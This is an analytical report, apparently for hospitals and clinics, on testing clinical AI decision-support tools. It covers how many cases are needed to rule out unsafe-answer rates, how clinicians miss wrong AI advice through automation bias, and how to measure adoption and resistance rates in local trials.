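In 2024, Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult, which gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. One case had too little documentation to grade. Of the other 99 answers, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3 on a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), and the team judged none of them unsafe (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

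That result is encouraging, but it leaves room for a fairly high rate of unsafe answers. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a test of 99 cases finds no unsafe answers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 99, or about 3%, by the rule of three. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024, so a 3% rate would have meant about 1,100 unsafe answers in three months.

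The same calculation tells a hospital how many cases it needs.

| Unsafe rate to rule out | Cases needed if none is unsafe | Cases needed if one is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 3% | 100 | 160 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |

To rule out an unsafe answer rate of 1%, the bladder infection clinic would need 300 different cases. Running 60 cases five times would not be enough. Even a model with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving no unsafe answers in 300 cases, so the clinic should decide beforehand whether to extend the test to 475 cases if it finds one. The rule also assumes that graders notice every unsafe answer. If they notice only half, the true rate could be about 6% even when they find no unsafe answers in 99 cases.

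Agweyu and colleagues later reviewed 1,469 answers from the same version of AI Consult. The panel considered 115 of them (7.8%) potentially harmful, including the 37 major concerns (2.5%). If 7.8% of answers had been unsafe by the audit's standard, the audit would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and the two groups probably judged harm differently. Most of the major concerns were omissions, such as failing to object to a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes, and Penda's own team may not have counted these as unsafe. If the true rate was 2.5%, the audit would have had about an 8% chance of finding no unsafe answers.

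A third figure comes from the later randomized trial of the tool, in which an expert panel judged 42 of 1,000 outputs (4.2%) somewhat unsafe or worse (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial differed from the audit in too many ways for this figure to show that the tool had deteriorated. It tested a second version, which had different instructions and ran automatically. The panel read only outputs behind the most serious alerts, while the audit sampled all kinds of cases. The panel members were outside family physicians instead of Penda's own staff, and their scale combined "unsafe" with "inappropriate". To compare the versions fairly, the same graders would have to score random outputs from both without knowing which was which.

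### What to test again after a change

The hospital should keep its cases, definitions and graded answers so that it can repeat the test when something changes.

| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The model or its version | All cases, with several runs each, then a short silent trial |
| The prompt or settings | All cases, because fixing one problem can cause another |
| The guidelines or documents it searches | Every case those sources cover, and a random sample of the rest |
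| The part of the chart it reads | All cases, with extra ones whose key facts are old or in scanned letters |
| The model used as a grader | The answers that clinicians have already graded |

Changing the chart settings so that the model reads only the last 30 days may save money, but it would exclude the brain bleed that the man with atrial fibrillation had six weeks earlier. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a summary of a patient's full history cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days.

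The hospital in that study gives each reusable task an identifier and logs every use with the response and its citations. Staff can rerun the task after a model change and find out who used it while it was faulty. Local testing also led to changes in the tasks. When clinicians evaluated discharge summaries, they concluded that the model should keep the practitioner's wording about medication and not calculate doses.

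Retesting usually takes less time than the first test because the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same cases and have clinicians grade only the answers where the recommendations differ. It should add recent cases each time and remove those whose correct answers have changed with the guidelines. It should not give the vendor the whole set, since the vendor could then adjust the product to those cases.

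### What a small clinic can do

A clinic with a few doctors can grade 60 consecutive cases and perhaps 15 dangerous ones for each product, but not 300. At five minutes per answer, this takes each of two graders a little over six hours, plus some time for repeat runs that give different advice. The software may cost almost nothing. Penda paid $7.81 in model charges for all 1,469 reviewed consultations.

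If none of the 60 ordinary answers is unsafe, the clinic has ruled out an unsafe-answer rate above about 5%. That may be enough for drafting replies about normal test results if a clinician approves each one, but not for letting the software choose blood thinners without approval. The clinic can do a simple version of a silent trial by running the day's cases through the model after the last patient has left.

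Clinics that use the same product can also share the work of testing. Five clinics with 60 cases each can pool them into a set of 300, provided they use the same version, prompt and definition of an unsafe answer. Each should still look at its own results, because a drug that four of them stock may be unavailable at the fifth.

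## How clinicians miss wrong advice

A model that passes its local test will still give some wrong advice, and the reviewing clinician has to notice it. If 3% of the advice is wrong and a doctor reviews 40 pieces a day, about six of the 200 pieces in a five-day week will be wrong. The doctor may well know enough to reject all six, but nobody points them out, and in experiments clinicians often let such errors through.

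### Why a careful reader can miss an error

People have limited attention, and they use advice to decide when they can stop looking. A doctor who would once have checked the drug list, the kidney test and the last hospital letter reads the model's recommendation instead. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. All of these conditions may well apply when a doctor is clearing the inbox at 6:30 pm.

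The first answer a person sees also affects how they read everything after it, which is called anchoring. Suppose a draft reply tells a mother that her vomiting child probably has a stomach virus. A doctor who reads the draft before the mother's message will take the vomiting as confirmation and may overlook the child's thirst. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 153 primary care doctors who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others saw the suggestion first. When the suggestion was wrong, seeing it first led to worse results. Doctors deferred to the AI especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

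Trusting a model that has usually been right is reasonable, so the habit is hard to break. A clinician who checks 50 good drafts learns that checking finds nothing. The clinician's trust can grow even while the model is doing badly, because missed errors may never come to light. A harmed patient may go to another doctor or never connect the harm with the reply.

Clinicians also miss wrong advice when they think it comes from a person. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. Warning staff that advice comes from a computer may therefore achieve little by itself.

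When advice comes with an explanation, the reader checks whether the explanation makes sense instead of working out what is wrong with the patient, and a language model's explanation nearly always makes sense. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles. A wrong suggestion lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when it came with only a confidence figure, and by 21.1 points when it came with a language model's explanation. The explanations rarely invented anything, but they often treated features that were only partly present or unclear in the photograph as signs of melanoma.

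The doctors in the study did not show this pattern, but medical students deferred to wrong suggestions more than experienced doctors did. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes clinicians more prone to automation bias. It probably depends on how much the reader already knows, and a surgeon looking up a thyroid drug may be closer to the students than to the experienced doctors. (The next section covers the effect of adding citations.)

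Omissions are even harder to notice, because the reader needs an independent idea of what the answer should contain, and the model's answer easily replaces that idea. In a study that Sánchez describes, Taib and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in breast screening. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see. Still, the result is worrying for anyone reviewing a language model's advice, because most of the severe errors in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues were omissions.

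### The evidence before language models

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. By 2012 they had studied it enough in health care for Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt to publish a systematic review of how often it occurs, what influences it and what might reduce it.

Some early evidence comes from software that reads electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The article also cites a study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall.

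In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) told 27 radiologists that a new AI product would suggest a BI-RADS category for each mammogram. BI-RADS is the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a finding is. The researchers had invented the product and wrote the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the suggestions, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

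| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more often than the right one after a wrong suggestion. Sánchez cautions that the suggestions were wrong far more often than they are in clinical systems, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a screening clinic.

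Explanations did little to help in another study. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that, in a study led by Jabbour, predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Doctors trained to use AI

Training is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations.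 For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored it for its list of possible diagnoses, its use of evidence and its proposed next steps. The average score was 73.3% in the group with errors and 84.9% in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases in the group with errors and 90.5% in the control group.

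These averages understate the problem in the flawed cases, because the group with errors also received three good recommendations. If its physicians matched the control group's 90.5% on those three, their 76.1% average means they chose the correct diagnosis in about 61.7% of the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in either group chose to consult ChatGPT. The physicians who read the wrong advice may therefore have done worse than 61.7%.

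The gap of 28.8 percentage points probably reflects both the harm from the errors and the help the control group got from correct advice. In three cases, the group with errors lost that help and also had something misleading to read. How much each contributed depends on how the physicians would have done without ChatGPT, which the trial did not measure. The following table shows the split for three assumed values of that unaided performance.

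| Assumed accuracy without ChatGPT | Loss of correct help | Harm from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5.5 points | 23.3 points |
| 75% | 15.5 points | 13.3 points |
| 65% | 25.5 points | 3.3 points |

The distinction matters to patients because a doctor who follows the model's wrong advice does worse than before the hospital bought it, while one who merely loses its help does as well as before. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation because it compared right suggestions only with wrong ones. Taib and colleagues avoided this by also having the same readers work without AI.

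The trial also can't show that training is useless, as Sánchez points out, because every participant had been through the course. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. What it does show is that 20 hours of training is not enough to make clinicians reliable reviewers. (A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt to think again, which a later section describes.)

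Clinical experience may protect clinicians from wrong advice better than a course on AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents assessed breast imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model, some deliberately wrong. They chose the correct management in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell markedly among early-stage residents but stayed stable among advanced ones. This is more hopeful than the older experiment's result for very experienced radiologists but, like that experiment, it compares wrong advice with right advice.

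### When the doctor would have made the same mistake

A doctor who agrees with wrong advice may have reached the same wrong answer independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a way to estimate how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, in cases that the researchers chose for their difficulty. An AI assistant listened and produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some.

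When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. So much of the agreement was not due to automation bias. The 17-point difference may reflect the assistant's influence, but the study was too small to rule out chance (P = 0.09). At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

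A doctor can miss a model's error even when reviewing its advice completely independently, because both rely on the same patient history. If the patient's symptoms point to the wrong disease, both may get the diagnosis wrong. More time or a warning will help only if it leads the doctor to find new information, for example by asking another question or ordering a test.

### Replies that doctors approved

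Drafted replies to patients come closer to the review that many clinics already rely on. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 practicing primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulated inbox. Four drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

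- a typo in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the four flawed AI drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Five recognized the problem in the reply about the child. Afterward, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

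Between 35% and 45% of doctors sent each flawed draft without any edits. But at least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. They may have added a greeting or softened a sentence. A clinic that treats edits as evidence of careful review would therefore count some doctors who missed the blood clot as careful reviewers. Checking a draft's tone is a separate task from checking it for danger, and fixing the wording may distract doctors from the medical content.

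The four errors also required different kinds of checking. A doctor can spot a misspelled drug name by reading the draft slowly, but needs current knowledge to spot outdated vaccination advice. The errors about the clot and the child were mainly omissions, and the evidence for them was in the patient's message. To catch them, a doctor had to read that message and form an opinion before accepting the reply, which gave sensible advice for a different illness.

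Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because the drafts were generally reliable, with no significant errors in 14 of the 18. That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote replies from scratch, so it can't rule out that some would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft, though they would have been very unlikely to make the same typo. With only four errors, a different set could have produced a considerably higher or lower catch rate.

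### Evidence that doctors resist wrong advice

The skin disease study by Xu and colleagues is the clearest counterevidence. Each of the 153 doctors assessed 12 cases, and the AI was wrong in two or three of them. Doctors who saw a language model's explanation did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that Xu attributes this to the doctors already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the explanation against their training.

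The test was very hard, however. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice can't make a doctor miss a diagnosis they would have missed anyway, so it could lower their average accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points. This makes the result weaker evidence of resistance to wrong advice than it seems, particularly since the same doctors did worse when they saw a wrong suggestion before forming their own view.

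*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study in real clinics, a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients before they saw the specialist and wrote a report with possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. Their consultations lasted 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't.

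To find out whether the specialists were adopting PreA's conclusions, the researchers trained a classifier to tell from a doctor's note whether the patient had used PreA. They took 576 notes on patients who had and 300 on patients who hadn't, and kept a third for testing. The classifier's F1 score, which combines false and missed identifications and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.57, about the same as tossing a coin for each note would give with this mix. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments also showed no detectable difference between the two groups of notes.

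Tao and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the model's content. It is good evidence that PreA did not change the notes broadly, for example by making doctors order many more tests. It is also evidence against wholesale copying, although the trial made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone.

But the test was unlikely to detect the errors that matter for review. The researchers planted no wrong advice and did not track what happened when a report was wrong. If 5% of the 576 reports gave a wrong diagnosis and every specialist accepted it, about 29 notes would contain a plausible but wrong diagnosis, each probably a different one. A classifier that compares the two sets of notes for general differences would almost certainly miss them. It would be just as hard to detect that a doctor had followed correct advice if the doctor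 would have reached the same conclusion alone.

Missing records also weakened the comparison. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the doctor's in 66.7% of cases and rarely conflicted with them, but in more than a quarter of cases the doctor had recorded no diagnosis. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the diagnostic suggestions among PreA's most valuable features, so some were presumably using them, whether or not their notes changed. The trial shows that a chatbot can shorten consultations without obviously changing what doctors write, but it doesn't show how often doctors catch wrong advice.

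Other evidence suggests that people catch some kinds of error well. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so a reader can find it without knowing much about the patient, whereas a treatment plan can be wrong and still read sensibly.

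### Would clinicians do better in practice?

There are good reasons to expect better results with real patients. A doctor who knows the child and can telephone the mother has more information than a written case provides. Doctors may also take more care when errors have consequences, and nurses, pharmacists and patients may catch what the doctor misses. The specialists in the Chinese trial could check the report by examining the patient, which readers of a written case cannot do.

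Study participants also have advantages that clinicians lack in practice. The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far longer than most doctors can spend on a message, and they had no patients waiting. Participants also know that someone will examine their answers. Errors were common, appearing in half of the cases in Pakistan and 22% of the drafts in the simulated inbox, so a participant who noticed one had reason to look for more. A clinician whose model is wrong once in 50 times gets little such warning. The high error rates make these experiments a poor guide to how many patients would be harmed. The experiments may also overestimate the share of errors that clinicians would catch in practice.

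Records from practice rarely establish whether clinicians noticed wrong advice, because they show only what clinicians did. Medical Economics (2026) describes a pilot of software that writes visit notes, in which 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors and clinicians signed nearly 15% without editing them. Some of the unedited notes may have been good ones that the clinician had read closely. The edits to the rest suggest that most clinicians were engaged, but the doctors in the simulated inbox also edited drafts and still sent dangerous ones.

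The electrocardiogram study is more useful because it counted the wrong diagnoses that clinicians accepted. They caught about 75% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with a catch rate of 33% in the simulated inbox. If a model made 30 errors in 1,000 outputs, clinicians would miss seven or eight at the first rate and 20 at the second. The gap may have more to do with the task than with simulation, since a clinician can check a heart rhythm against the tracing on the same page. A hospital should expect a lower catch rate when the evidence is harder to check, such as a scanned letter three screens away.

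## Measuring what clinician and model achieve together

A catch rate shows how clinicians handle wrong advice, but a hospital also needs to know whether they do better with the model than without it. The usual test compares their average accuracy on a set of cases before and after they see the advice, but that average can rise even when clinicians change some right answers to wrong ones.

### What an average conceals

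Suppose two clinics each test their doctors on 100 cases, and at both the number of right answers rises from 70 to 80 with the model's help. At Clinic A, the doctors corrected 12 wrong answers and changed two right answers to wrong ones, while at Clinic B they corrected 25 and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones. In practice, 15 patients at Clinic B would get the wrong care because their doctor had read the advice, compared with two at Clinic A.

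In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior physicians and from 42.2% to 68.8% among less senior ones. These gains are large, but a hospital can't tell from the averages alone whether its doctors would behave like those at Clinic A or Clinic B.

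Other common measures have similar gaps. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to rely on AI. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often they switched to its answer. A doctor who agrees with the advice may have already thought the same, and one who switches may switch to a wrong answer. Trust surveys are weaker still, because people can trust a system highly just for agreeing with them. All but two of the experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, so this research provides little evidence about clinicians.

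### Adoption and resistance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a test in which each person decides alone, sees the advice and then decides again. The first decision matters because it separates a doctor whom the advice misled from one who would have been wrong anyway. The test yields two rates, which Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In plainer words, they are an adoption rate and a resistance rate:

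adoption rate = times the clinician changed to the model's right answer ÷ times the clinician was wrong at first and the model was right

resistance rate = times the clinician kept a right answer ÷ times the clinician was right at first and the model was wrong

The adoption rate and the resistance rate should both be close to 100%. A doctor who always follows the model has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, and a doctor who always ignores it has the reverse, so neither rate means much without the other. Cases where the doctor and the model agree from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the model.

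*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also divides the adoption rate (the share of right advice that people followed) by the share of wrong advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. The ratio doesn't show how high either rate is. It is 2 both for doctors who follow 90% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice and for doctors who follow 20% and 10%.

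Clinicians can score high on both rates only if wrong advice differs from right advice in some way they can recognize. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if it doesn't, people do best by always following whichever is right more often, the model or their own judgment. A hospital has to measure whether its reviewers can beat that rule.

### Forty-six physicians and 736 decisions

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates in dermatology. They built a tool, CORA, that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. For this test it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can install on its own computers and keep unchanged.

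The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed the original choice. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

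Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The adoption rate was 64.3% (110 of 171) and the resistance rate was 64.6% (31 of 48). So the physicians were using some judgment, but they abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time when CORA contradicted it.

The published counts are detailed enough to work out what happened to all 736 decisions.

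| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 44 |

In the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong, the physician never found the right answer. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from simply thinking again. But if thinking again had helped much, at least a few of these answers would probably have improved, though those questions may have been the hardest.

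The bottom row also shows how a resistance rate differs from a catch rate. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician ended with the right answer in 31 of them, or 34%. That is close to the 33% of errors that doctors caught in the simulated inbox, although the tasks were very different. The resistance rate is much higher, at 65%, because it excludes physicians who did not start with the right answer.

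### When a citation seemed to support the answer

The results changed sharply with the physicians' own ratings of the citations.

| Physician's rating of the citations | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suspect the cause is passages that cover the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer. For example, a passage about treating rosacea may be accurate but leave out which treatment suits the type in question.

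These subgroups are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. The comparison is also observational, because the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have read the passages more generously. They were told to judge support separately from correctness, but that is hard to do. The study therefore shows that apparent support goes along with deference, but not how much of the deference it causes.

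Relying on the citations was also reasonable. By majority rating, CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a citation supported its answer and 65.8% of those where none did. Physicians who saw support corrected 93 wrong answers and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones.

The physicians in the bottom row resisted wrong advice 92% of the time, which preserved 23 right answers. But they also rejected right advice 33 times out of 50, so they lost more right answers than they preserved. A hospital that measured only resistance would have rated them highly despite this net loss.

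### The model's score without the physicians

Chanda and colleagues note that the assisted physicians did no better than CORA itself. The paper's data imply that CORA alone scored 644 out of 736, or 87.5%, against 82.6% for the physicians who had its help. Of the 521 cases the physicians first answered correctly, CORA was right in 473 and wrong in 48. It was also right in 171 cases that they first got wrong.

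The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. If they had resisted CORA's errors at the same rate, they would have had to adopt 85% of its corrections, instead of 64%, to match its score. A physician who always chose correctly between the two answers would have scored 94.0%, so the physicians could have outscored CORA by choosing better between the answers they already had.

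The comparison favors CORA in some ways. The researchers used only the 45.5% of questions in the larger set for which CORA's search had found enough relevant text. Most of the questions came from public examination collections that the model may have seen in training. But Llama-4 Scout is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger model would probably have widened the gap.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had found a similar gap two years earlier in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 US physicians to solve written cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4, and scored their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

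That trial is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is long outdated and 29 of the 50 physicians had never used a language model or used one less than once a month. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the physicians had to write their own. Physicians may have asked poor questions, held on to their first impressions or dismissed good suggestions, but as Sánchez points out, the trial tested none of these explanations. The researchers could not calculate adoption or resistance because the physicians with GPT-4 had it from the start and recorded no answer before using it.

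Pooling studies has not settled how much language models help clinicians. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians working with and without language models. Only two could be combined for diagnostic accuracy. Assisted clinicians were right 1.59 times as often as unassisted ones, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with a large gain or a large loss in accuracy. Two studies of broader scores for diagnosis and management showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points, but the range predicted for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Clinicians with a model did not always do better than the model alone.

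*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and estimated the benefit more precisely, at a small 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of assisted physicians would do better than the average unassisted one. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reviewed 52 clinical studies of medical AI in general and found that AI can help clinicians, especially junior ones, but that clinician and AI together rarely get the full benefit of their different strengths.

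There is fairly good evidence that a model's advice improves clinicians' answers on average, but much weaker evidence that a clinician's review improves the model's answers.

### The case for leaving the clinician out

Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued from results like these in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026) that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians with or without AI in five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argued that adding a human to correct the AI's errors will probably make its performance worse.

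The best evidence in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Working together improved results when the humans were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. The article also cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for internists on a subset of them. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

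The dermatology counts partly support them. Even in disagreements where the physician saw no supporting citation and one side was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25. On that set of questions, always accepting CORA's answer would have produced more correct answers than the physicians' judgment did.

A written case differs from a hospital patient because someone has already examined the patient and decided which findings to include. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without physician oversight. Physicians had summarized the cases that GPT-4 solved, so the trial didn't test whether the model could interview a patient or recognize that someone looked gravely ill.

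*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models that read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews with 108 early-career clinicians who watched the recordings. The models more often marked symptoms as impossible to assess, particularly those that an observer has to see. The two best models still scored higher than 64% of the clinicians. But a clinician who has seen the patient may have information that the model lacks, and review should help most in those cases. The physicians in the dermatology study had no such advantage, since they and CORA worked from the same text.

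Question banks also leave out local context, such as whether the clinic has run out of the recommended drug or the patient refused it last year.

Its score also treats all errors alike. The 31 model errors that the physicians rescued would have justified their 67 wrong final answers if the average rescue had prevented more than about 2.2 times as much harm as the average wrong answer caused. That could easily be true if the model's errors were like prescribing a blood thinner for the man with a recent brain bleed and the physicians' errors were like choosing a less effective skin cream. The reverse is also possible, and the counts don't show which is true.

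A study can also miss rare but disastrous errors. The dermatology study's 320 questions would probably include no example of an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue that medical AI works reliably only on common presentations, so automating routine work would leave clinicians with the hardest cases and fewer chances to maintain their skills. They did not test this in an experiment, and o3's results on complex cases count against the claim that AI is reliable only on common presentations. The concern about skills applies however good the model is. Emanuel and colleagues share it, but they see the loss of physicians' skills as another reason to rely on AI.

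In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that better performance on a task may not mean better health. In a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care, a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failure. The model in that trial assisted clinicians, so the result doesn't count against AI alone any more than it counts against AI with review. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found that rigorous, patient-centered evidence remains scarce, which limits the case for either approach.

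Responsibility is another good reason to keep a clinician in charge of the patient. Somebody has to explain decisions to the patient, notice when the plan isn't working and answer for mistakes, and who is liable for an AI's errors remains largely unsettled. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians have to be in the loop because care is delivered to people, and he doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practicing medicine. But the need for someone responsible doesn't justify assuming that the clinician's edits make each piece of advice safer.

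For most uses, a higher score therefore doesn't justify dropping review, but a hospital can't assume that review adds safety either. It should be most willing to drop review before acting on the model's advice where the model has all the relevant information, any harm would be minor and reversible, and the hospital's own test shows that reviewers turn right advice into wrong decisions more often than they correct wrong advice.

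### Running the test on one's own staff

The dermatology study's procedure is simple enough for a hospital to copy. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions in 20 to 30 minutes, although real charts will take longer. The following version uses 12 clinicians and 24 cases.

1. **Choose the cases.** Take them from the set that clinicians graded in local testing, with 18 in which the product's advice was right and six in which it was wrong. Use errors that the product really made, including omissions, and write extra ones only if there are too few. Avoid cases that everyone gets right alone, because they reveal nothing about adoption.
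2. **Decide how to score them.** Break the advice into separate decisions, such as the drug, the dose and the follow-up, and reuse the definitions of dangerous answers from local testing.
3. **Record a first decision.** The clinician reads the chart and writes down a plan that can't be changed later.
4. **Show the advice on the product's real screen, with its sources.** The clinician then records a final plan. Log the time taken and whether they opened a source, and give no feedback until the end.
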